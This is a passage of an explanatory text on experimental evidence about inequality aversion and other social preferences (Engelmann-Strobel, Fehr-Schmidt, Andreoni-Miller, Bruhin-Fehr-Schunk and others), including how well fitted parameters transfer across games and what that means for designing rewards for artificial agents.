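If C's own payoff is not the lowest, C prefers the equal split in the first comparison when δ (delta) is above 0.93 and in the second when it is above 0.5. We can't tell from the percentages whether people share a single delta of about 0.93, with some noise, or are split between those who mostly want to maximize the total payoff and those who mostly protect the worst-off, because both would produce shares much like these.

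### Three people, three divisions

Engelmann and Strobel asked economics and business students in Berlin to choose one of three divisions of money among three people. Only the choice of the participant who turned out to be person 2 counted. In most tasks person 2's own payoff was the same in every division, so person 2 had no selfish reason to prefer one. The table lists five of the tasks, each with 30 participants, and gives payoffs in German marks in the order person 1, person 2, person 3. Division A always has the largest total.

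| Task | A | B | C | Chose A, B, C | Fehr-Schmidt choice | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax, no conflict** | 17, 10, 9 | 18, 10, 5 | 19, 10, 1 | 87%, 7%, 7% | A | A |
| **Tax, conflict** | 21, 12, 3 | 17, 12, 4 | 13, 12, 5 | 40%, 17%, 43% | C | C |
| **Envy** | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | 70%, 27%, 3% | C | A |
| **Rich chooser** | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | 27%, 20%, 53% | A | C |
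| **Poor chooser** | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | 60%, 7%, 33% | C | Any |

When helping the poorest person also raised the total, 87% chose to help. When giving the poor person 2 marks meant taking 8 from the rich one, support fell to 43%. In the rich chooser's task, most people picked C even though A has the highest total and scores best on the Fehr-Schmidt formula. Of the motives listed, only concern for the person with 2 marks is a reason to pick C. In the poor chooser's task, the lowest payoff is 4 whichever option is chosen, so the choice is between total payoff and equality. There, 60% chose the highest total and 33% chose the most equal split.

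The two tax tasks were also meant to compare Fehr and Schmidt's model with Bolton and Ockenfels's, which favours the opposite end of the menu in both. In an earlier pair of tax tasks with 136 participants, 60% of choices matched Fehr and Schmidt's model and 23% matched Bolton and Ockenfels's. Engelmann and Strobel attributed the difference to maximin preferences, because Fehr and Schmidt's prediction in these tasks is always the division best for the poorest person.

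Fehr and Schmidt's prediction for the envy task depends on their assumption that alpha is at least as large as beta. Moving from A to C takes 6 marks off the rich person's lead and adds 4 marks to the chooser's lead over the poor person, so C scores higher than A if 6 × alpha exceeds 4 × beta. With an alpha of 0.24 and a beta of 0.37, the meta-analysis's averages for one-person division tasks, the three divisions score within 0.02 of one another. The task is therefore strong evidence against the assumption and weaker evidence against the formula without it, as Engelmann and Strobel noted.

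In a version of the envy task where person 2, who made the choice, received 7 marks under A and 9 under C, 77% still chose A, giving up 2 marks.

### A term too many

Engelmann and Strobel also combined the tasks in a logit model. People were significantly more likely to choose a division when its total or lowest payoff was higher, but neither Fehr-Schmidt term had a significant effect. When they left out the lowest payoff, a combined measure of inequality became highly significant. In their data, inequality aversion seemed to matter mainly when it could serve as a proxy for concern about the worst-off.

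But the regression has an identification problem of its own. Write D for half the sum of the gaps to people who have more than the chooser, and E for half the sum of the gaps to people who have less. In a group of three,

total payoff = 3 × own payoff + 2 × (D − E)

Own payoff, D and E together determine the total payoff. Adding a weight v on the total therefore affects a person's choices in the same way as lowering alpha by 2v, raising beta by 2v and increasing the weight on own payoff. As a result, someone who values the total looks like someone who minds being behind less and being ahead more.

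An analyst has to drop one of the four terms, and Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) objected in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that the conclusion depends on which one. Engelmann and Strobel's first regression dropped own payoff. Dropping the aheadness term instead makes the total insignificant, and dropping the total makes behindness aversion highly significant. The objection is correct for the regression, but it doesn't apply to the raw choices in the rich and poor choosers' tasks. A reward that includes all four terms has the same redundancy, so two designers could give different weights to agents that behave identically.

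### The dispute over economics students

Fehr and colleagues had a second objection, which became the centre of their published comment in 2006. Engelmann and Strobel's participants were studying economics or business, subjects that may attract people who value a large total and that also teach its value. They repeated the poor chooser's task with several groups, who knew in advance that they were person 2:

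| Group | Number | Largest total (A) | Middle (B) | Most equal (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economics and business, Berlin (original)** | 30 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| **Economics and business, Munich** | 109 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| **Economics and business, Zurich** | 58 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| **Other students, Munich** | 83 | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| **Other college students, Zurich** | 36 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
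| **Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich** | 162 | 33% | 15% | 52% |

The original result held up among economists but reversed among other participants. Across the new data for this task and the conflict version of the tax task (with the chooser's payoff lowered to 9), economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than other participants to choose the most equal division, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. There was practically no difference between right-wing and left-wing participants.

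In a separate comment published the same year, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels reported an experiment in which groups of three voted by majority between an equal division and an unequal one with a larger total. According to *Social Preferences and Voting* (2008), preferences for equity dominated in these votes.

Engelmann and Strobel published a reply alongside the two comments and repeated its main points in a later survey, *Preferences over Income Distributions* (2007). Against Bolton and Ockenfels, they argued that the votes offered much larger gains in equality than in the total, and always included a perfectly equal division, which seems to have a special appeal. The Berlin tasks had offered only unequal divisions. They accepted that the total might matter less to people other than the Berlin students, but pointed out that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley sessions had not relied on economists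 and that the results had still supported social-welfare preferences. They also noted that the Berlin students had been in their second or third week of classes, which makes teaching an unlikely cause of their choices but leaves self-selection as a possible one.

The replications have far more participants than the original, and they make it hard to argue that people normally prefer the larger total in these tasks. They are weaker evidence for inequality aversion. Moving from A to C in the poor chooser's task takes 6 marks from the richest person and gives 2 to the person in the middle. Someone who dislikes being behind will approve, but so will a competitive person and, as Engelmann and Strobel point out, someone who values a mark for the middle person at least three times as highly as a mark for the richest. That last person gives priority to people with less but doesn't object to inequality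 itself.

Evidence is mixed on whether such results carry over to strategic games. Fehr and colleagues had economists play an ultimatum game before two of the tasks, and the share choosing the largest total fell by 25 percentage points in one and 15 in the other. Martin von der Twer tried something similar with several preceding games and found no such fall, according to Engelmann and Strobel's survey. In a bargaining experiment, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) found that many pairs gave up an equal division for an unequal one with a larger total, so concern for the total, or for one's own larger share of it, can persist when people negotiate.

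Other experiments showed that people's concern for the poor extends beyond the person with the lowest payoff. In four-person tasks run by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, protecting the worst-off person or raising the total could greatly reduce the second poorest person's payoff, and few participants were willing to make that tradeoff. An agent rewarded only for the minimum and the total would make it, because the second poorest person's loss would affect its reward only through the total.

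Individuals also varied in their motives. Linda Kamas and Anne Preston gave each participant ten tasks of the Berlin type. They classified 27% as inequality-averse, 25% as caring about both the total and the lowest payoff, and 14% as selfish, and could not classify about a third. About three quarters of the inequality-averse group needed an alpha larger than beta in some tasks and smaller in others, so no single pair of parameters fitted their choices.

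Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who had backed different models in this dispute, later reviewed the field together. They conclude that a considerable majority of the broader population has some form of inequality aversion or altruism and that people who are mostly selfish are a minority.

### Giving at different prices

In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether each person's giving was consistent across different choices. Each participant made between 8 and 11 dictator decisions, which differed in the amount available and in how much the recipient gained from each token the dictator gave up. The price of giving is low when the recipient gets several tokens for each one the dictator gives up.

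Their test relies on revealed preference. If a person picks one outcome when another was available, the first must be at least as good as the second to that person. Suppose a dictator has 100 tokens, which can be passed on one for one, and keeps 40 and gives 60. Later the same dictator has 60 tokens, each worth 4 to the recipient, and passes on 5, leaving 55 for the dictator and 20 for the recipient. In the first decision, (55, 20) was available with 25 tokens to spare. In the second, (40, 60) was available with 5 to spare. The choices therefore imply that each outcome is strictly better than the other, so no utility function that rises with both payoffs can explain them. With more decisions, the test also checks for longer loops of the same kind. If there are no loops, some well-behaved utility function fits every choice.

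According to Engelmann and Strobel's survey, about 98% of Andreoni and Miller's participants made choices that a utility function could explain. Of these, 47.2% were exactly or nearly selfish, 30.4% acted as though they wanted to equalise payoffs, and 22.4% acted as though they wanted to maximise the total.

Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits gave participants many more budgets in a 2007 study and estimated a separate utility function for each person. They used the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, which economists also use for ordinary consumer choices:

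U = [a × own^k + (1 − a) × other^k]^(1/k)

The parameter a is the weight on one's own payoff. The parameter k, which can be at most 1, sets the curvature, or how readily the person trades one payoff for the other. At k = 1 the formula is the weighted average introduced at the start, and if a is also one half, it ranks outcomes by the total. As k falls towards minus infinity, with a strictly between 0 and 1, the person comes to care only about the smaller of the two payoffs and so equalises them. If a is 1, the person is selfish whatever the value of k.

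Take a dictator with 100 tokens who passes on t of them, each worth m to the recipient. For k below 1, the best gift satisfies

t / (100 − t) = [(1 − a) / a]^(1/(1 − k)) × m^(k/(1 − k))

A dictator with a = 0.667 and k = 0.5 and another with a = 0.941 and k = −1 both pass on 20 tokens when a token is worth the same to both players, so one decision at that price can't distinguish them. When the experimenter quadruples every token passed, the first dictator's ratio of tokens passed to tokens kept rises from 0.25 to 1. That dictator now passes on 50 tokens, and the recipient gets 200. The second dictator's ratio falls to 0.125. That dictator passes on only 11 tokens, because 11 now give the recipient 44, more than 20 did before.

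The sign of k determines how people respond when giving becomes cheaper. If k is positive, they give more tokens, which raises the total payoff. If k is negative, they keep more tokens for themselves, though the recipient still gains. If k is 0, the formula's limiting case, they pass the same number of tokens at any price.

Fisman and colleagues also found that nearly all participants were consistent or close to it, but their preferences varied widely. A clear majority gave more weight to raising the total than to reducing inequality. Very few were pure cases, though. In a three-person version with 65 participants, only 3 gave equal weight to everyone's payoff and only 1 looked solely at the lowest. The way people traded equality against the total when their own payoff was involved correlated strongly with the way they did so when only other people's payoffs were.

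These numbers may overstate selfishness. In both studies, each participant also received money from someone else's decision. Engelmann and Strobel point out that a person who wants equality might keep everything if they expected others to do the same.

The CES function also cannot explain why someone would destroy money, because when a is between 0 and 1 the score rises with both payoffs. Andreoni and Miller ran extra games in which dictators could not redistribute tokens but could lower their value for both players, and 22% did so when they held fewer tokens than the other person. Fisman and colleagues added step-shaped budgets that let people cut one payoff without raising the other. Nearly a quarter of the choices on those budgets wasted money, either the recipient's or the chooser's own. Someone who passes the revealed-preference test on ordinary budgets may still be spiteful or willing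 to give up money for equality, because those budgets offer no chance to show either.

The near-universal consistency is of limited help to a designer choosing a reward. Suppose three agents with different rewards each receive 100 tokens, and every token passed is worth 4 to the recipient. The selfish agent keeps all 100. The equalising agent passes 20, so both players end up with 80. The agent that maximises the total passes all 100, leaving itself with nothing and the recipient with 400. All three would pass the revealed-preference test with no violations at any set of exchange rates, so a designer cannot use the test to choose among their rewards.

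## Do the estimates carry over? The same people in several games

Andreoni and Miller's participants chose consistently, but they were playing the same game at different prices. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) gave the Fehr-Schmidt model a harder test. They used two games to measure each person's alpha and beta, then predicted from these what the same person would do in other games.

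### Two measurements, four predictions

The experiment took place at Royal Holloway, near London, with 72 participants, none of them economists. Each played four two-player games once, in every role, and learned nothing about other people's choices until the end. A random draw then decided which game counted for payment.

Alpha came from an ultimatum game over £20. Responders stated for every whole-pound offer whether they would accept it. If someone's lowest acceptable offer was £6, Blanco and colleagues assumed that an offer s of £5.50 would leave that person indifferent, and calculated

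α = s / (20 − 2s)

which gives 5.5 / 9, or 0.61.

Beta came from a modified dictator game with 21 choices. One option was always £20 for the dictator and nothing for the other person, and the alternative was an equal split that rose from nothing each to £20 each. Someone who first chose the equal split at £10 each was presumably indifferent at about £9.50. Beta is 1 − x/20, where x is the amount each person gets at the point of indifference, so this person's beta is about 0.525. An ordinary dictator game would show only whether beta was above or below 0.5.

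Blanco and colleagues dropped eleven people who switched back and forth between options and analysed the other 61. The spread of alphas was close to Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, while betas were somewhat higher. The correlation between alpha and beta was −0.03, and 23 people had a beta larger than their alpha. The meta-analysis had raised doubts about Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions using mostly group averages, and in this study the assumptions failed for individuals.

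The other two games were a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the dilemma, the players got £14 each if both cooperated and £10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the cooperator £7. A second mover who exploits a cooperator gains £3 and opens a gap of £10, so under the formula, anyone with a beta above 0.3 should cooperate in response. In the public goods game, each player had £10, and every pound contributed returned 70p to both. Contributing cost 30p per pound, and anyone with a beta below 0.3 should have contributed nothing.

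The model also predicts that proposers with a beta above 0.5 will offer half in the ultimatum game, and that first movers in the dilemma will cooperate if their alpha is below 0.52 and they correctly judge how many others will reciprocate.

| Decision | People the model picks out | People who did it | In both groups | Expected in both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer half** | 33 | 29 | 18 | 16.2 |
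| **Contribute nothing** | 20 | 17 | 7 | 5.6 |
| **Cooperate first** | 30 | 21 | 10 | 10.3 |
| **Return cooperation** | 41 | 23 | 19 | 15.5 |

The last column is the product of the two totals divided by the number of people, which is 59 for offers, because two people offered more than half, and 61 otherwise.

### Right totals, wrong people

In the first three rows, the predicted and actual totals do not differ significantly. But the model barely did better than chance at predicting what each person would do. It predicted that 20 people would contribute nothing to the public good, and 13 of them contributed something.

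A total depends only on how many people fall on each side of a threshold. Any overlap from 0 to 17 people would have produced the same two totals in the second row, so a model can match the group's totals exactly and still be wrong about most of its members.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. The model predicted far too much cooperation, but beta was related to individual choices. Of the people with a beta above 0.3, 46% returned cooperation, compared with 20% of the rest. The model was still right about only 35 of the 61 people, fewer than the 38 it would have got right by predicting that everyone would defect.

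Blanco and colleagues argue that the formula picks up different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. A responder who rejects £5 may be retaliating, which doesn't help much in predicting whether the same person would risk cooperating first. Still, people who returned cooperation also tended to make higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49), contribute more (0.41) and cooperate first (0.43), so they were not choosing at random. Nine people were cooperative in all four decisions and eleven in none. The formula fits the nine poorly, because it predicts low alphas for people who risk cooperating first, and theirs were slightly higher than other people's. Blanco and colleagues suggest that such people follow a norm of cooperating and demanding cooperation in return.

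Each parameter rests on one list of choices, so careless answers would weaken the correlations even if preferences were perfectly stable. Some of the model's success in predicting totals also depends on convenient assumptions about what people expected. If participants had known the true distribution of alphas and betas, the model predicts that nobody would have contributed to the public good, but 44 people did. A curved penalty for inequality would not have fixed the individual predictions, because the tests relied mainly on how people ranked relative to one another.

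An analyst who fitted only a representative agent would have seen little of this. Fitted to all the games together, the model gave an alpha of 0.91 and a beta of 0.38, both clearly above zero and close to the 1999 averages. But the fitted noise parameter, mu, was 13.16. Blanco and colleagues divide utility by mu in their choice rule, so a larger value means noisier choices. With that much noise, the representative agent returns cooperation 52% of the time, which is close to chance, while 38% of the real participants returned it.

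### The same measurements in other groups

*Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools* (Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter, 2015) repeated the measurements of alpha and beta with 717 people. The participants were students in Nottingham and in Izmir, Turkey, and American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

| | Royal Holloway | Nottingham | Izmir | Mechanical Turk |
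|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median alpha** | 0.611 | 0.269 | 0.026 | 0.410 |
| **Alpha of 4.5 or more** | 13% | 7% | 24% | 17% |
| **Median beta** | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| **Alpha smaller than beta** | 38% | 55% | 59% | 51% |
| **Consistent enough to include** | 85% | 82% | 45% | 91% |

Beta carried over well from one group to another, but alpha did not. The Izmir figures cover fewer than half of the students who took part there, and Beranek and colleagues could not tell whether the extreme alphas came from misunderstanding or from a real difference between societies.

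The same participants also rated how satisfied they would be with various outcomes of a dispute over an invention or a plot of land. Beranek and colleagues used each participant's 84 ratings to estimate both parameters again, this time from stated preferences. In the ratings, between 77% and 87% of each group minded being behind at least as much as being ahead, whereas in the games more than half of each group minded being ahead more.

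Individuals' stated and revealed parameters were only weakly correlated across all three groups, at 0.13 for behindness aversion and 0.28 for aheadness aversion. Unpaid ratings may be unreliable because respondents have no money at stake, or they may measure feelings while the games measure what people will give up money for. For example, a person can resent a low offer and still take it. A designer who derives a reward from satisfaction ratings would therefore tend to penalise being behind more heavily, relative to being ahead, than people's choices justify.

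### A more favourable result from Denmark

*Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2019) studied a broad sample of the Danish population and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Participants made 14 choices between 50 kroner for each person and an unequal division. In seven of these choices, the unequal division gave the other person 75 kroner and the participant between 20 and 58. In the other seven, it gave the other person 25 and the participant between 42 and 80. The researchers estimated each participant's alpha and beta from the points where they switched between the equal and unequal divisions. There was no proposer, so retaliation could not affect these estimates. Of the 885 people who made these choices, 650 were consistent enough to include.

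Hedegaard and colleagues used the parameters to predict behaviour in two games. In a trust game, the second mover could honour the first mover's trust, which left 40 kroner for the second mover and 80 for the first, or betray it and take 90, leaving 20. The formula predicts that a person will honour trust if

7β − 4α > 5

so anyone with an alpha of zero or more needs a beta above 0.71. The prediction was right for 474 of the 650 people, or 73%. In a four-person public goods game, where participants could contribute up to 50 kroner, it was exactly right for 22%.

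The 73% overstates how well the formula predicts individual choices. People the formula expected to honour trust were 23 percentage points more likely to do so than others, but the prediction explained less than 3% of the variation in choices. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that nearly three quarters of second movers made the same choice, in which case predicting that choice for everyone would have worked about as well.

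In the public goods game, the prediction explained about 6% of the variation. When the formula predicted that one person would contribute 10 kroner more than another, the actual difference averaged about 2 kroner. The measures of how people treat others when ahead and when behind explained 4% of the variation in contributions, and adding what participants expected others to contribute raised this to 60%. Part of that increase may arise because generous people expect others to be generous too, rather than because expectations affect contributions. The measure of benevolence when ahead still helped to predict contributions after Hedegaard and colleagues controlled for expectations.

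None of 21 other characteristics, including age, income, IQ, personality and political attitudes, predicted behaviour in either game better than social preferences did, but social preferences were still a weak predictor. Giving in a standard dictator game did not predict behaviour in either game.

The Danish and London results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The Danish predictions correspond to correlations of about 0.16 in the trust game and 0.25 in the public goods game. The London experiment had only 61 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, and the experiment would often have missed effects of this size. It found a correlation of 0.13 between beta and contributions.

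The Danish experiment also suggests some stability over time, because participants had played the public goods game more than a year before the 14 choices. Hedegaard and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand that found cooperative behaviour was correlated across five games played 124 days apart. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, look for similar stability using a few preference types. The evidence for alpha is weaker, since Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that rejecting ultimatum offers was unrelated to behaviour in other games.

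### When the incentives change

A restriction that seems harmless in one game can rule out common behaviour in another. In *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, Gavassa Pérez (2022) had the same people play two versions of a two-person public goods game. In one version, each token contributed returned 0.6 tokens to each player, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In the other, it returned 1.2 tokens to each, so even a selfish player would contribute everything.

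Most of the people who contributed unconditionally in the second version had made their contributions depend on the other player's in the first. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can produce this pattern if beta is above 0.4 and alpha is below 0.2. But Fehr and Schmidt required alpha to be at least as large as beta, which excludes that combination. More than half of Beranek and colleagues' participants had an alpha smaller than their beta.

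Gavassa Pérez also asked participants to rate the morality of every combination of contributions on a scale from −50 to +50, and used the ratings to define a rule of avoiding whatever the person considered blameworthy. This rule, inequality aversion and maximin preferences best explained behaviour across the two versions. Reciprocity and concern for the total payoff helped explain behaviour only in the version where contributing paid off.

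### Outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, invited 363 people to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days. On the second day, the participants played seven dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. As they left, a research assistant asked them for help carrying boxes, for the use of a phone, or for a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

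Most people helped with the boxes (88%) or lent their phones (70%), and 33% to 58% gave money, depending on the cause. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared each of eight game decisions with behavior in the five situations and with a combined measure of donations, which produced 48 correlations. Only one was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Most correlations between the games, however, were significant.

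Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did not estimate a utility function, so this is a test of the games themselves. It is also a weak test of any single situation, because each participant faced only one, leaving 44 to 73 people per situation. There is also little variation to explain when 88% of people help.

The version published in 2019, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, added a meta-analysis of earlier studies. About 40% of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were significant, and the average was 0.14. A true correlation of 0.14 would usually go undetected in groups as small as those in London. But if all 48 pairs had been related that strongly, roughly eight should have reached significance, so the new data suggest a link even weaker than the published average.

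### Formulas against machine learning

If formulas transfer poorly, more flexible methods might do better. The clearest comparison comes from risky choices that affect only the chooser's own payoff. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted economic models and machine-learning algorithms to some groups of participants, then tested how well they predicted the amounts of money that other groups considered equivalent to various lotteries.

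Within a single group, the algorithms usually predicted slightly better. To compare performance on new groups, Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the new group. For cumulative prospect theory, a standard economic model of risk, the 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, they were 1.02 and 6.42. The economic model's advantage disappeared when every group had faced the same lotteries, so it seems to come from handling unfamiliar lotteries. If social choice works the same way, which this experiment cannot establish, designers have a reason to prefer a simple formula when they expect the environment to change.

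A newer method uses a language model to predict social and strategic choices. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a model short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and had it play standard games. For each person who had played at least five roles, they held out one choice, found the profile that best matched the person's other choices, and used it to predict the held-out one. They compared these predictions with those of machine-learning models that had the advantage of training on data from the held-out game, and report that by this standard the profiles matched almost all participants well.

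These profiles therefore transfer reasonably well, but they contain more than social preferences. Jackson and colleagues closely matched the overall pattern of human choices using only risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, without a separate score for altruism or fairness. They caution that a good fit does not show that people have these motives. A language model may also have learned from published research how people usually play such famous games. *General Social Agents* (2025) addresses this with new three-player games that were not in the model's training data. It reports that prompts drawing on Charness and Rabin's theory worked in these games, and it warns against prompts with no basis in theory.

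### Using a reward in a new environment

Unlike a person, an artificial agent can apply one formula in every game, but its behaviour may still surprise a designer who has checked it in only one. Suppose an agent has the alpha of 0.91 and beta of 0.38 fitted to the London data, without the noise. When the other player cooperates in the London dilemma, cooperating scores 14 and defecting scores 13.2, so the agent always cooperates, although 62% of the participants defected. In the Danish trust game, honouring trust scores 3.6 and betraying it scores 63.4, so the same agent always betrays. A designer who had tested only the dilemma might have expected it to repay trust.

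Tennant and colleagues directly tested a separate question, whether a language model trained in one game behaves the same way in another. Even if training works perfectly, the evidence from people gives little reason to expect parameters fitted in one game to reproduce human behaviour in a different one. There is even less reason to expect them to reproduce a particular person's behaviour, which matters if the agent is meant to act on that person's behalf. A designer can check by fitting the parameters in one kind of game, using them to predict choices in another, and comparing their accuracy with that of always guessing the most common choice.

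The reward also does not specify what the agent should expect from others. In the London public goods game, an agent with a beta of 0.38 does best by matching whatever it expects the other player to contribute. Two agents with this reward will each contribute nothing if they expect nothing from each other, and £10 if they expect £10.

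## A few types instead of one average person: Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk

Modeling everyone as one representative agent hides the differences between people, while a separate estimate for every person can be too noisy to use. A finite mixture model is a compromise that sorts people into a few types and estimates each type's parameters and share of the population. Bruhin and colleagues fitted such a model to the choices of students in Zurich, then tested whether knowing people's types was enough to predict what they would do in other games.

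### How the model sorts people

Suppose 40% of people are generous and give in any one choice with a probability of 0.8. The other 60% are selfish and give only by mistake, with a probability of 0.1. Someone gives in the first three of four choices and keeps the money in the last. A generous person would do this with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024, and a selfish person with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Nobody knows the person's type in advance, so the model weights these two figures by the types' shares:

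0.4 × 0.1024 + 0.6 × 0.0009 = 0.0415

With K types, the likelihood of person i's choices is

π₁ × f₁(i) + π₂ × f₂(i) + … + π_K × f_K(i)

where π_k is the share of type k and f_k(i) is the probability that a member of type k would make all of person i's choices. In practice f comes from the logit rule, applied to a utility formula with that type's own weights and noise, and the analyst estimates the shares and parameters by maximum likelihood.

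Bayes' rule then gives the probability that person i belongs to type k:

τ_k(i) = π_k × f_k(i) / [π₁ × f₁(i) + … + π_K × f_K(i)]

The probability that the person in the example is generous is 0.4 × 0.1024 / 0.0415, or 99%. After the first gift alone, it would have been 84%. With a hundred choices per person, most of these probabilities are very close to zero or one.

Each type's parameters depend on who belongs to it, and membership depends on the parameters, so analysts commonly start with a guess and alternate between the two. The computer calculates everyone's membership probabilities, then re-estimates each type's parameters, weighting each person by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Bruhin and colleagues started with a procedure of this kind and then maximized the likelihood directly. The search can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby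 but not the best overall, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

The analyst also has to choose K. Bruhin and colleagues did not rely on AIC, which tends to pick too many types, or on BIC, which has done poorly at this task in simulations. They used the normalized entropy criterion:

NEC(K) = E(K) / [L(K) − L(1)]

L is the log-likelihood, and E, the entropy, is the sum of −τ × ln τ over all people and types. The 99% case above contributes 0.07 to E, while someone with an even chance of belonging to either of two types contributes 0.69. A low NEC means the model sorts people cleanly relative to how much it improves the fit. NEC is undefined for K = 1, so it can't show whether types are needed. To test that, Bruhin and colleagues checked whether a representative agent failed to explain some common behaviour.

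### Three types of student

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk recruited 200 students in February 2010, and 174 of them came back three months later. After excluding 14 who kept switching back and forth as the price of helping rose, they analysed 160.

In each session, participants made 117 choices between two divisions of money. In 39, the other person had played no part. Another 39 followed a kind move. For example, the other person could have taken 530 points and left the chooser 550, but let the chooser decide between 1,050 (with 270 for the other person) and 690 (with 390). The last 39 followed an unkind move. For example, the other person could have taken 880 points and left the chooser 590, but let the chooser decide between 450 (with 1,020 for the other person) and 210 (with 720).

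The model uses the two-player Fehr-Schmidt utility function, except that alpha and beta can have any sign. It adds a third parameter to the weight w on the other person's payoff after a kind move, and a fourth after an unkind one.

The representative agent put a positive weight on the other person's payoff both when ahead and when behind. The one-type model could therefore account for choices that lowered that payoff only as errors, yet up to 20% of participants paid to lower it. The log-likelihood for the first session rose from −5,472 with one type to −4,921 with two and −4,202 with three, and three types had the lowest NEC in both sessions. The table gives the estimates for the first session, then the second.

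| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Behindness averse | Representative agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 41%, 36% | 47%, 54% | 12%, 10% | |
| **Weight when behind (minus alpha)** | 0.159, 0.193 | 0.065, 0.061 | −0.437, −0.328 | 0.083, 0.098 |
| **Weight when ahead (beta)** | 0.463, 0.494 | 0.130, 0.095 | −0.147, −0.048 | 0.261, 0.245 |
| **Added after a kind move** | 0.151, 0.099 | −0.001, −0.005 | 0.170, −0.028 | 0.072, 0.029 |
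| **Added after an unkind move** | −0.053, −0.082 | −0.027, −0.019 | −0.077, −0.015 | −0.042, −0.043 |

For the behindness-averse type, only the weight when behind differs reliably from zero.

A person who puts weight w on someone else's payoff will pay up to w / (1 − w) dollars to give them a dollar, because the gift adds w to the score and paying p subtracts (1 − w) × p. A strong altruist will pay up to 86 cents when ahead (0.463 / 0.537), 19 cents when behind, and $1.59 when ahead and after a kind move by the other person. A moderate altruist will pay up to 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.

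Bruhin and colleagues say behindness-averse people would spend 78 cents to reduce the payoff of someone who has more by a dollar. They get that figure by dividing 0.437 by 1 − 0.437. But in their formula, the weight these people put on the other person's payoff is negative, so the divisor should be 1 + 0.437, which gives 30 cents.

When ahead, the representative agent would pay at most about 35 cents to give the other person a dollar, which matches none of the three types. Without noise in its choices, it would always give at a price of 25 cents, although about 60% of the students belong to types that would refuse. At 50 cents it would never give, although the strongly altruistic 40% would.

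### Did people keep their types?

Three types also gave the most stable results. With two or four types, the estimates changed significantly between February and May. With three, the shares and weights did not change significantly when the test left out the response to kindness, but the test rejected stability when Bruhin and colleagues included it.

Individuals' types were less stable than each type's share of the sample. Although the model assigned almost everyone to a type with near certainty in each session, only 121 of the 160 participants (76%) had the same type both times. Chance alone would have produced about 41%. The model classed 19 people as behindness averse in February, and 9 of them were in that type again in May. A membership probability of 99% therefore describes how well a type fits a person's choices in one session, not how likely the person is to fit that type three months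 later.

### Predicting other games from a type

In the second session, the same people played ten trust games. If the first player trusted them, they could keep 1,200 points and leave the other player nothing, or give the other player 900 points, which cost them between 0 and 900 points depending on the game. They also played two games in which they could pay 10, 20 or 30 points to raise or lower the other player's payoff by ten times as much. The table shows how much of the variation in behaviour each set of predictors explained. Every row includes personality, cognitive ability and demographic characteristics.

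| | Trust games | Reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal characteristics only** | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| **With predictions from the person's type** | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| **With predictions from the person's own estimates** | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| **With both** | 37.4% | 30.2% |

The types required 12 preference parameters and the individual estimates 640, yet the individual estimates did slightly worse on their own.

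The jump from 5.9% to 34.9% makes both methods look better than they are. A person's characteristics are the same in all ten trust games, so they cannot explain why people return trust less often when it costs more. Any formula that puts some weight on money can explain part of that. The comparison between types and individual estimates does not have this problem, because both take the cost into account.

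The type-based predictions also missed some important behaviour. Without noise, the second-session estimates imply that strong altruists return trust at every cost up to 800 points, moderate altruists only when it is free, and behindness-averse people never. Strong altruists were by far the most trustworthy, but the other two types often returned trust at low and medium costs. The estimates also imply that neither altruistic type ever punishes, because the parameter for unkindness is too small to make the total weight negative. In fact, both types punished unkind moves, so an agent with these weights would be too tolerant, like one built from Charness and Rabin's estimates.

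### Why a coarse grouping can win

An individual estimate reflects both a person's real preferences and the noise from a limited number of choices. For Bland's participant, who made 78 choices in this experiment, the 95% range for beta corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18. A type's beta is far more precise, with a standard error of 0.02 or 0.03 for the two altruistic types, because the noise mostly cancels out across dozens of people. But it ignores real differences between members of the type.

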